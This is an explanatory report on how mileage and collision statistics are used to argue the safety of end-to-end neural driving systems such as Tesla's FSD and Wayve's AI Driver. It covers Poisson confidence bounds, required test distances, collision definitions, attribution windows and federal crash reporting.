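# Statistical safety arguments for end-to-end neural driving systems

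## End-to-end driving and the need for statistical evidence

A statistical safety argument uses counts of the miles a driving system has covered, its collisions and near-collisions, and the times a human took over to estimate how safely it will drive in future. Such arguments matter most for systems built around one large neural network. The best-known examples are Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) and the AI Driver of the British company Wayve. Nobody can inspect such a network and work out what the car will do at the next junction, so developers and regulators rely on the car's driving record instead.

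### Modular and end-to-end designs

Older self-driving software is a chain of separately built parts. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, for example, a perception module turns the camera images into a list of objects, including the cyclist's position and speed. A prediction module estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on Wayve's approach, explains that engineers write the planner's decisions by hand. They might set a minimum gap for overtaking.

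The great advantage of such a system is that people can follow what it is doing. Its drawbacks, according to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), are complexity and errors that pass from one module to the next. If perception puts the cyclist half a metre too far to the right, the planner works from the wrong position. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that a perception module can score well at detecting objects and still lose information the planner needed.

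*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines an end-to-end design as one that treats the whole chain, from sensor data to a planned path or a set of controls, as one learning task with no hand-written driving rules in between. The term has since broadened. Guan and colleagues point out that many current systems keep internal structure, such as a learned map of the surroundings, and count as end-to-end because all of it is trained to improve the final driving. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes a way of training. Waymo's own network qualifies even though it has three modules.

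Developers train these networks largely by imitation. They record the sensor data and what a human driver then did, run the recording through the network, and measure how far the network's proposed path lies from the human's. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink that gap, and repeats this over a very large stock of recordings. Write o_t for the sensor data at moment t, a_t for the path the human took, and f_θ for the network with weights θ. Training then looks for the θ that minimizes

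average over t of D( f_θ(o_t), a_t )

where D is some measure of the distance between two paths. No term in that expression refers to a collision. The network drives safely to the extent that the recorded humans did, and that it copies them in the respects that matter.

Copying human drivers can go wrong in several ways. Wayve (2019), reporting on a system trained on 30 hours of driving, found that naive training produces a car that goes straight ahead at the average speed, because most driving is like that. The same view of a junction can also call for a left or right turn, so developers have to feed in the intended route. Small errors also compound. A car that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb is in a position that human drivers seldom get into, so the network has few examples to copy and the car may drift further.

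The remedies Guan and colleagues describe include training with synthetic disturbances, which teaches the network to recover, and reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from the results of its own driving. They also warn that a small distance from recorded trajectories (a low D) is limited evidence of safe driving. A safety case also requires letting the system drive and observing the results.

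Tesla introduced end-to-end driving with FSD version 12, which began reaching customers in January 2024, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024) reported. According to the release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ in the software for city streets. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has said that the modular code was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

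Wayve had no such changeover because it had relied on learning since its founding in 2017. In spring 2019 it showed a car driving itself on roads new to it, using only cameras, a simple map and an end-to-end network, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*.

### Why inspection and proof fall short

Engineers usually assure vehicle software by writing down what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, then reviewing and testing that code. In a rule-based planner, for example, a reviewer can find the branch that stops the car at a red light, see which conditions trigger it, and test either side of each condition. Wayve's 2019 car, which drove through a junction with traffic lights, had no such branch. Its response to the lights was encoded somewhere in its neural network's weights, and no reviewer can identify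 a set of weights and confirm that it covers every red light.

Tesla's FSD was already partly unreadable before version 12, because it used neural networks for vision and nobody could read how the car recognized a red light. Version 12 removed the readable part of the system that came after recognition.

Even if a reviewer could read the weights, there would be no complete definition of good driving to check them against. Traffic law covers part of it, but competent drivers also judge when it is reasonable to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver. Hand-written rules were incomplete too, but they at least gave the reviewer a list of what the engineers had thought of.

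In Europe, Tesla needed exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which governs driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed. In *Article 39*, its online file of evidence for the exemption request, Tesla describes a network that imitates good human driving and chooses its path by continuous probabilistic optimization. Tesla argues that this makes the system "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

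Under one of the five exemptions, Tesla wants the car to be able to exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. The speed requirement is yes-or-no, but Tesla supports the exemption with evidence about how often the car keeps to the speed of traffic. It offers 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car was over the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle around it.

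Tesla's statement conflates two issues. The network is learned and probabilistic, which explains why nobody can confirm compliance by reading it, but not why the car must go faster or corner harder than the regulation allows. Ordinary code placed after the network can cap both speed and cornering, and Guan and colleagues list safety filters among the structures that end-to-end systems often retain. Tesla objects to the caps because it thinks the learned behavior is better, a claim that needs evidence about how the car drives. Complying with the caps also shows very little about safety, because a car that stays under 50 km/h may still move when it should have stayed stopped.

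Researchers can mathematically prove some properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to a particular input will not change the output. But a theorem about traffic would need to define a pedestrian in terms of raw pixels from eight cameras and model how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The proof would hold only for that model, which leaves out some of what happens on real streets. Better theorem-proving would not fix this, because the problem lies in the proof's assumptions. Guan and colleagues still list assuring safety at runtime, while the car drives, as an open problem in the field.

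Waymo's design can be partly checked module by module because its engineers know what each module should do. They can check, for example, whether the sensor module found every object in a scene. Dolgov, who runs a competitor to companies building single-network systems, calls those designs "wildly inadequate" for reaching full autonomy safely and at scale. Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than either side admits, citing a "safety expert" subsystem in Wayve's own diagram. Even a correct list of objects does not establish whether the car should pull out, so Waymo also needs road statistics.

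Scenario tests remain useful, but they also become samples of the system's behavior. Tesla reports more than 230,000 of them on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. The car passed all but about 77 of 6,974 roundabout tests, or 98.9%. A failed test can lead an engineer to a faulty line in hand-written code, but with a network it leads to more training, which may change behavior elsewhere, so the assessor is left with a pass rate.

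### Levels of automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels in its standard J3016, two of which matter here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and stay responsible. At Level 4, the system needs no human fallback within the conditions it is designed for, such as one part of a city in ordinary weather.

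The levels of driving automation indicate who is responsible, although people often read them as a scale of skill. Tesla classes FSD (Supervised), the version it sells to car owners, as Level 2, and quotes the standard's statement that the level "expresses the design intention for the feature". A car can cross a city without anyone touching the wheel and still be Level 2, because its maker has given the driver the job of watching and stepping in, while a slow shuttle on one fenced route can be Level 4. This reading is correct, although it also suits Tesla, which can advertise an advanced system while the driver carries the responsibility.

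Tesla now operates both supervised and driverless systems. FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026 and was available in nine EU countries, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results. The Netherlands was the first of these countries, in April. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, listed driverless robotaxi rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and a service in the San Francisco Bay Area that uses FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla plans to let owners add their cars to the robotaxi fleet in the second quarter of 2027, for driverless use only where that fleet already operates.

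On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether that figure includes miles with a supervisor on board. The driverless total at the end of September was just under 2 million. Reaching 10 million nine weeks later would take growth of about 20% a week. That is possible, since Tesla had reported double-digit weekly growth, but a total that may include supervised miles is of little use as a measure of exposure for a Level 4 claim.

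Wayve's public service is much smaller. On September 3, Wayve and Uber began offering rides across London, excluding airports (Wayve, 2026). Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that a licensed driver sits behind the wheel and that London's transport authority has approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial.

Statistics from supervised miles measure the performance of the network and the human driver together. Tesla acknowledges this in its European file, where it lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates.

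### The parts of a statistical argument

Every statistical safety argument of this kind has the same five parts, and an assessor can look for each in turn. Tesla's main collision study provides an example.

| Part | In Tesla's European file |
|---|---|
| Claim | FSD (Supervised) has fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving, on every class of road |
| Event count | Collisions in which an airbag or other non-reversible restraint deploys |
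| Exposure | Nearly 2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in 2025 |
| Baseline | Teslas that people drive manually, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking |
| Assumptions | The two sets of miles are comparable, and future driving will resemble past driving |

The incidence rate ratio (IRR) is the system's event rate divided by the baseline's, where each rate is the number of events divided by exposure. As a hypothetical example, if the system has 20 major collisions in 100 million miles and the baseline has 50 in the same distance, their rates are 0.2 and 0.5 per million miles. The IRR is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the system has 60% fewer major collisions per mile.

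Tesla reports an IRR of 0.31 on arterial roads and 0.60 on local access roads. When the baseline is Teslas without active safety features, these fall to 0.10 and 0.29. Both comparisons use the same FSD miles and differ only in the baseline, so readers can't interpret a percentage without knowing which baseline it uses. Tesla also publishes a comparison with a US average that it estimates from government crash and mileage records, and that baseline relies on its own assumptions.

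Most of the disagreement is about the assumptions. Tesla separates its miles by road type, but concedes that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. If drivers switch FSD on in easier conditions, the ratio falls even if the network is no safer. Tesla therefore describes the comparisons as observational associations, not causal estimates.

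The inference from past to future is harder to check. It requires that the next release drive at least as well as the ones that produced the data, that the operational profile (the mix of roads, weather and traffic) stay similar, and that people continue to supervise as they did. Tesla's European request also requires the inference to hold across continents. Its collision rates for FSD come from North America, while its engineering fleet had covered about 793,000 miles in eight European countries, with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. Another billion miles in Texas would make the estimate of the American rate more precise but would not show how far that rate applies to European roads.

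## Working out how many miles a safety claim needs

A mileage total means little without knowing how often the event in question happens. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the American figures for 2013 as 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. That is an average of one reported injury every 1.3 million miles and one death every 92 million. A million miles without an injury or death is therefore weak evidence about a system's injury rate and almost no evidence about its death rate.

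### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Suppose collisions happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Their number over a fixed distance then follows the Poisson distribution. Write λ for the rate per mile and n for the miles driven, so that λn is the expected number of collisions. The probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = (λn)^k · e^(−λn) / k!

A car that averages 0.5 major collisions per million miles would be expected to have 2 in 4 million miles, but there is a 14% chance of none and a 5% chance of five or more, so two developers with equally safe cars could publish very different records.

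For a clean record k is 0, and the formula shrinks to e^(−λn). An assessor wants to know how bad the system could be and still have produced that record. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n event-free miles, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3 million event-free miles, for example, the limit is one event per million miles. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of at least one event during the test would have been more than 95%. The true rate may be far lower than the limit. The limit does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. That claim would require a prior belief about the system, which also reduces the miles needed if an assessor can justify it.

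The upper limits in Tesla's tables of North American collisions are based on 3.7 where this formula has 3. Tesla's intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, which makes the upper limit a little more conservative. In the first quarter of 2024, for example, FSD covered 3.4 million miles on arterial roads without a major collision, and Tesla gives an upper limit of 1.08 major collisions per million miles.

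For a given mileage n, the upper bound on the event rate rises to 4.7/n after one event, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. A developer whose car crashes at mile 2 million can keep driving but can't restart the count at zero, because with enough restarts even a terrible system will eventually produce a crash-free run of any length.

### Kalra and Paddock's distances

Kalra and Paddock use nearly the same mathematics, treating each mile as a separate trial. To show with 95% confidence that fully autonomous cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. Using that level here would cut the distance to about 64 million miles.

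The 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if there are no deaths. A system twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of completing it without one, so it would usually fail the test.

Estimating the death rate takes many more miles. The standard deviation of a count of x events is about √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√x. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

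Showing that a system is 20% better than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, but at that distance a system that really is 20% better would still fail the test half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ_s · ( (1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_h − λ_s) )²

where λ_h is the human rate and λ_s the system's. The 1.645 holds the risk of passing a system no better than humans to 5%, and the 0.842 holds the risk of failing the better system to 20%. The answer is 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove: a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

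| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Airbag collisions (28.5 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the baseline, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 10.5 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 337 million |
| Rate 20% below the baseline, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 434 million |

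The death and injury columns come from Kalra and Paddock and cover all American vehicles. The airbag column applies their formulas to manually driven Teslas with active safety features in Europe. Those cars had 2,229 major collisions in 7,826 million miles from January to October 2025, or 0.285 per million miles. The rate for the same kind of car in North America was 0.51, so the required distances there would be a little over half as long.

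Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic because they assume the human rate is known exactly. The rate they use comes from a single year, but it changes over time (there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994). Injuries and crashes are also underreported, by 25% and 60% respectively according to one study they cite. A test that allowed for this uncertainty would need even more miles.

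Their best-known conclusion, that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", depends partly on the assumed fleet of 100 cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts the 8.8 billion miles but notes that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover them in 14 years. By late April 2026, Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million FSD miles a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take ten months.

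Tesla has already driven enough miles to estimate its rate of airbag collisions in North America. Its file lists 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion FSD miles in the first ten months of 2025, which gives a rate of 0.20 per million miles with a margin of about 10%. But a human was supervising throughout. Kothari reports that Waymo, which runs without drivers, has over 200 million autonomous miles. That is fewer than the 275 million needed to support a claim about fatalities, even if nobody had died.

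### Tesla's engineering test in Europe

Tesla had far fewer miles in Europe, where its engineering fleet drove 993,940 miles with FSD and had no major or minor collision "due to FSD performance". The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such collisions at 3.0 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in Europe had 0.285 major collisions per million miles, so the FSD test had too few miles to rule out a rate ten times as high.

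A system as safe as those manually driven Teslas would average 0.28 major collisions over this distance, and the chance of none is e^(−0.28), or 75%. A system twice as dangerous would have none 57% of the time, and one five times as dangerous 24% of the time. The engineers also did more of their driving on highways, where collisions are rarer, than customers do. Matching the baseline to the engineers' mix of roads raises the 75% to 78%.

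The absence of minor collisions strengthens the evidence, because they are more common than major ones, at 0.89 per million miles for manually driven Teslas in Europe. But a system no better than manual driving would still have about a 31% chance of recording no collisions of either type. The comparison also favours Tesla, because the baseline includes every recorded collision, whoever caused it, while Tesla's count of zero includes only collisions it would attribute to FSD.

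In the same program, trained operators drove 1.95 million miles by hand to collect training data, and they had no collisions either. The upper limit on their collision rate is 1.5 per million miles, half the limit for FSD. One would expect careful professionals to have a clean record on these roads with or without the network.

The test establishes very little about individual road types. FSD covered about 60,000 miles on local access roads, which gives an upper limit of 50 major collisions per million miles, about 80 times the rate for manual driving on those roads. Tesla's table of these mileages is titled "Mileage Data and Conservative Upper Bounds", but it lists only miles and collisions.

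Tesla's file is also inconsistent about the distance. Its summary gives 793,000 miles in eight countries, but the figures for those countries add up to 811,888, and another table gives 755,922 for 2025 alone. The larger total covers more countries than the eight listed, which may explain part of the gap. At 793,000 miles, the upper limit is 3.8 per million and an average system would have an 80% chance of a clean record. This doesn't change the conclusion, but an assessor should get a single exposure figure, with dates and countries, before accepting any rate.

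In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Zero incidents in 380,000 miles gives a 95% upper limit of 7.9 per million miles. Even if "notable" covers every collision that deploys an airbag, cars with the crash rate of manually driven Teslas in North America would have an 82% chance of matching that record.

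### Testing the assumptions

These calculations all assume a constant rate. If the rate changes, for instance with snow or holiday traffic, event counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, because in that model the variance of a count equals its mean. This extra variance is called overdispersion, and it makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

Tesla checks for overdispersion by dividing the variance of the daily collision counts by their mean, over 304 days. When the ratio exceeds 2, it switches to a negative binomial model, which lets the underlying rate vary. Manual highway driving (with active safety features) averaged 8.0 major collisions a day with a variance of 29.3, a ratio of 3.7. An interval for that rate that accounts for the extra variance is about 1.9 times as wide as the Poisson one, since the width grows with the square root of the ratio. For FSD, the ratios for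 major collisions range from 1.01 to 1.05, and Tesla finds no overdispersion.

The result for FSD offers limited reassurance because the check can hardly detect overdispersion when events are this rare. If the daily rate has a standard deviation of c times its average, the ratio is 1 + c² × (mean daily count). The manual highway figures imply a c² of about 0.33. FSD had 0.47 major collisions a day on highways, so equally large swings would produce a ratio of 1.16, well below the threshold of 2. Over 304 days, chance alone moves the ratio by about 0.08, so the observed 1.04 doesn't rule out such swings, but they would widen FSD's interval by only about 8%.

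Slower changes are a bigger worry. On local access roads, FSD had 34 major collisions in 69 million miles from January to September 2025 (0.49 per million), then 15 in 13 million miles in October (1.16 per million). If the true rate had stayed at the average for the whole period, the chance of 15 or more collisions in October would have been only about 1%. The increase may be noise, though, because Tesla reports sixteen combinations of quarter and road type for 2025, and the chance of at least one result this unlikely among them is nearly one in five. An assessor should still ask what software Tesla was running that month.

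On urban collectors, the busier local roads, FSD's major collision rate did fall, from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, far more than chance would explain. A rate pooled over both years therefore doesn't accurately describe either one. Because the software keeps changing, the developer has to justify counting any miles driven on older versions.

Independence is harder to check from totals. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car on the same release has the same weights, so if the network misreads a new type of roadworks sign, many cars may misread it in the same week. If collisions came in clusters of three, a clean record would limit the rate of clusters to 3/n but the rate of collisions only to 9/n, and the developer would need three times as many miles to make the same claim.

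Finally, the calculations assume that the operational profile, including the mix of roads, does not change. In North America, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, against 46% of manual miles. If FSD kept its 2025 collision rate on each type of road but drove the manual mix, its overall rate would rise about 30%, from 0.20 to 0.26 major collisions per million miles. A driverless car has to drive the whole trip, including the streets where owners now prefer to drive themselves.

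### Musk's 6 billion and 10 billion miles

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given two self-driving mileage targets, which were for different things, though people often treat the later one as a revision of the earlier. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected "worldwide regulatory approval" to require on the order of 6 billion miles (10 billion kilometres). He was still giving that estimate when Tesla released FSD Beta 10.69.2, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*.

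The 10 billion figure dates from January 2026. Nvidia had just promoted its own driving system, and Tesla's supporters were arguing that Nvidia's system lacked real-world training, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Musk joined in, posting that roughly "10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*). By then FSD had driven about 7 billion miles, more than the 2016 target.

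Neither statement comes with a calculation. The 2016 plan gives no collision rate for regulators to verify and no confidence level. It compares Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, with the American average of one death per 89 million miles, and says Autopilot would soon have driven twice that far. At the average rate, that distance would produce two deaths on average, and one or none 41% of the time, so the comparison could not have shown much.

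Both targets are reasonable distances for testing a finished system. By Kalra and Paddock's method, if a system had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of 6 billion miles would have a 56% chance of showing that it was safer, and a test of 10 billion would have a 75% chance. But the method requires one unchanged system driving without supervision, and FSD's total comes from many releases with a human at the wheel.

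Musk's post, however, was about training data, and the Poisson model is only part of working out how much is needed. In 10 billion miles, a situation that arises once per billion miles will turn up about ten times, while one that arises once per 10 billion miles has a 37% chance of never turning up. To set a mileage target, Tesla would also need to know how many such situations exist, how dangerous they are, and how many examples the network needs before it handles them. A long tail of rare situations is a good reason to expect the target to be large, but not to choose 10 billion miles over 5 billion or 50 billion.

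Tesla's FSD passed 10 billion miles in May 2026. Electrek called the total "a marketing milestone" and doubted that any number of miles would make the system autonomous. Tesla plans to introduce driverless use of customers' cars about a year after reaching that total.

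## Counting collisions and miles

The calculations so far took Tesla's counts of collisions and miles as given. Both counts depend on definitions, and two published rates are comparable only if their definitions match.

### What counts as a collision

Tesla takes its definitions of major and minor collisions from a US regulation on crash recorders. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or other non-reversible restraint, even if that is only a seat-belt pretensioner, which uses a small explosive charge to pull the belt tight. A collision is minor if no such restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla doesn't count gentler collisions. For the first ten months of 2025 in North America, it lists 1,153 minor collisions with FSD, about three for every major one. The ratio is the same for manual driving with active safety features.

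The change in speed depends on what the car hits. If a car of mass M hits a stationary object of mass m at speed v, and the two move on together, the car slows by

Δv = v · m / (M + m)

A car that hits a parked car of equal mass at 16 km/h slows by 8 km/h, which just meets the threshold for a minor collision. But a 2,000 kg Tesla that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only 1.8 km/h, and the figure is similar for a cyclist. Emergency braking during the impact would add about 5 km/h, which still leaves the total under the threshold, so the pedestrian could die without the car registering even a minor collision.

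In its notes on the federal database of fatal crashes, Tesla acknowledges that some of them are "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". It doesn't name the objects, but pedestrians and cyclists fit the description. Such crashes are also hard to detect in manual driving, so the incidence rate ratio would still hold if FSD were as good at avoiding pedestrians, relative to humans, as it is at avoiding cars. The collision counts don't show whether it is, so an assessor should ask for a separate count of people struck.

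Tesla's count also misses some very severe crashes. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the count relies on cars transmitting their own data, and knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was too great. These omissions make both the FSD and manual crash rates too low. They bias the ratio of the two rates only if the share of crashes missed differs between FSD and manual driving. It might, since a larger share of FSD miles is driven at highway speed.

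### Attribution windows

Tesla counts a collision as FSD's if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Without this window, a collision would count as manual if the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, uses a 30-second window for crash reporting in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

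Suppose FSD turns onto the wrong side of a divided road. The driver takes over and looks for somewhere to turn round, but eight seconds after the takeover an oncoming car hits them and the airbags fire. The crash falls within the federal window but outside Tesla's. Tesla would presumably count it as a manual collision instead of an FSD one, which lowers the FSD rate and raises the baseline. If the other car had hit them four seconds after the takeover, both rules would have counted it as an FSD collision.

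Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to a sudden hazard. They can, but FSD is still active while they react, so crashes during that time count. The five-second window excludes crashes that happen more than five seconds after the driver takes over, even if the trouble began earlier.

A longer window also includes crashes that have nothing to do with FSD, such as a rear-end collision 20 seconds after the driver switched it off, but these should be few. If drivers take over once every 10 miles and then drive at 30 mph, extending the window from 5 to 30 seconds adds about 0.2 manual miles per handover, or 2% more exposure. On urban collectors, where the manual rate of major collisions is about twice FSD's, these unrelated crashes would raise FSD's count by about 4%. If the longer window raised the count by 20%, most of the increase would need another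 explanation. Tesla has the data to make this comparison but has published only the five-second count.

The federal rule also covers different events, so a crash can appear in either count without the other:

| Hypothetical crash | Tesla's count | Federal report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over from FSD 3 seconds before impact; the Tesla's airbags fire | Major, FSD | Yes |
| Driver takes over 8 seconds before impact; the Tesla's airbags fire | Major, manual | Yes |
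| FSD hits a cyclist; no restraint fires and the car slows by 2 km/h | None | Yes |
| FSD clips another car, whose airbags fire; the Tesla slows by 5 km/h | None | Yes |
| FSD runs into a car and slows by 10 km/h; no airbags fire and nobody is hurt | Minor, FSD | No |

Neither window shows what caused a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at over 70 mph and hit a house, killing a person inside. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The federal order requires a report of this crash no matter who was to blame. Counting crashes regardless of fault makes sense for a collision rate because the developer doesn't have to judge its own cases, but a single crash in the count therefore provides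 little evidence about the network.

### Which miles

The European file covers only cars with Hardware 4, the onboard computer that Tesla wants to launch in Europe. Tesla's public safety page covers nearly twice as many miles, presumably because it includes older cars and a longer period. The two overall rates are almost equal, at 0.200 and 0.196 major collisions per million miles. An assessor still can't substitute one for the other, because the rates for particular computers or roads may still differ.

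Both sources also combine data from different software releases. Tesla credits version 13, released at the end of 2024, with moving more FSD driving off the highway. The non-highway share rose from 32% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. Version 14 began rolling out in autumn 2025, so any twelve-month figure from early 2026 covers both versions.

Road type matters most. In the 2025 data, FSD had 0.12 major collisions per million highway miles and 0.34 per million elsewhere, nearly three times as many, so the boundary between them needs a clear definition. Koopman criticises the public page for giving no more detail than that roads are classified by map data, lane count and access controls. In one Pennsylvania data set that Koopman cites, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate of the state's turnpike, so it matters a great deal whether such roads are counted as highways.

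### Tesla's published figures

Until autumn 2025, Tesla's quarterly Vehicle Safety Report gave one main figure, the average distance between crashes for cars "using Autopilot technology". People use Autopilot, the older system, mainly on highways. Electrek (2025) notes that Tesla stopped publishing the report for over a year and, when it resumed in 2024, changed figures it had already released.

| Tesla's report | Driving covered | Miles per crash or major collision |
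|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | Autopilot technology | about 7 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Autopilot technology | 6.69 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Autopilot technology | 6.36 million |
| November 2025 | FSD, North America | 5.11 million (715 collisions) |
| February 2026 | FSD, North America | 5.3 million (830 collisions) |

The quarterly figures come from EVMagz and Teslarati's *Tesla Q2 2025 vehicle safety report*. In its headline, Teslarati credited FSD with the improvement over average drivers, although the figure was for Autopilot technology.

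In November 2025 Tesla replaced this series with a page about FSD alone, which listed 715 major collisions in over 3.6 billion miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*. FSD does far more city driving than Autopilot, so the drop from 6.36 to 5.11 million miles doesn't mean anything got worse. Tesla's last quarterly report gave 993,000 miles per crash for Teslas without Autopilot, as Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reported, while the February update gave about 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Those drivers can't have become twice as safe in a few months, so Tesla also seems to have changed how it counts.

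Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) summarised the February update, which lists 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. The rate, 0.189 per million miles, is 4% lower than in November, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reports that Tesla's page uses a rolling twelve-month total. Successive updates therefore share most of their data, and a worsening collision rate takes longer to show. When mileage grows about 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter supplies about a third of the twelve-month total, so a 30% jump in that quarter's collision rate raises the twelve-month rate by only about 10%.

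### Federal crash reports

The Standing General Order is the only other large source of crash counts. It applies to manufacturers and operators named by NHTSA. For a Level 2 system, a company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag in any vehicle, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Before June 2025, a crash also qualified if a vehicle needed towing, so totals from before and after that date cover different sets of crashes.

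Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla redacts all three on virtually every report and has withheld 99.9% of its narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Without the version field, outsiders can't separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes, or one release from another.

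Reporters have recovered a little of the missing information. Each report still shows the city, month, vehicle, speed and time of day, and Lambert matches these to local news stories about fatal crashes. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three new matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. This matching can identify individual crashes but can't produce a rate.

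Tesla files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 crash reports, nearly 4,000 so far, but that doesn't mean its cars are the most dangerous. Lambert believes Teslas also drive more assisted miles than any other make, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers whose cars transmit crash data learn of many crashes that other makers never hear about.

The reports contain no mileage because NHTSA doesn't ask for it. The order is meant to alert the agency to possible defects, and a single crash can point to one even when the miles driven are unknown. In a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators urged NHTSA to require companies to report miles travelled, fleet size and road type, along with the data behind their public safety claims.

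### Did the collision rate worsen in 2026?

Monthly federal crash totals for Tesla rose, but growth in mileage could explain the increase. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla recense 207 accidents avec l'Autopilot ou le FSD*, reports a record 207 crashes for May, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 for July, four of them fatal. If mileage grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 8% a month, 207 crashes in May would become about 241 in July with no change in risk per mile.

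The newsletter Motorhead (2026) makes the more serious case in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. It uses federal reports of Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed, and compares January to September 2026 with the same months of 2025. Non-highway crashes rose 186% to 414, and highway crashes rose 160% to 536. The total rose from about 351 to 950, a factor of 2.7. Motorhead concludes that miles per collision fell significantly.

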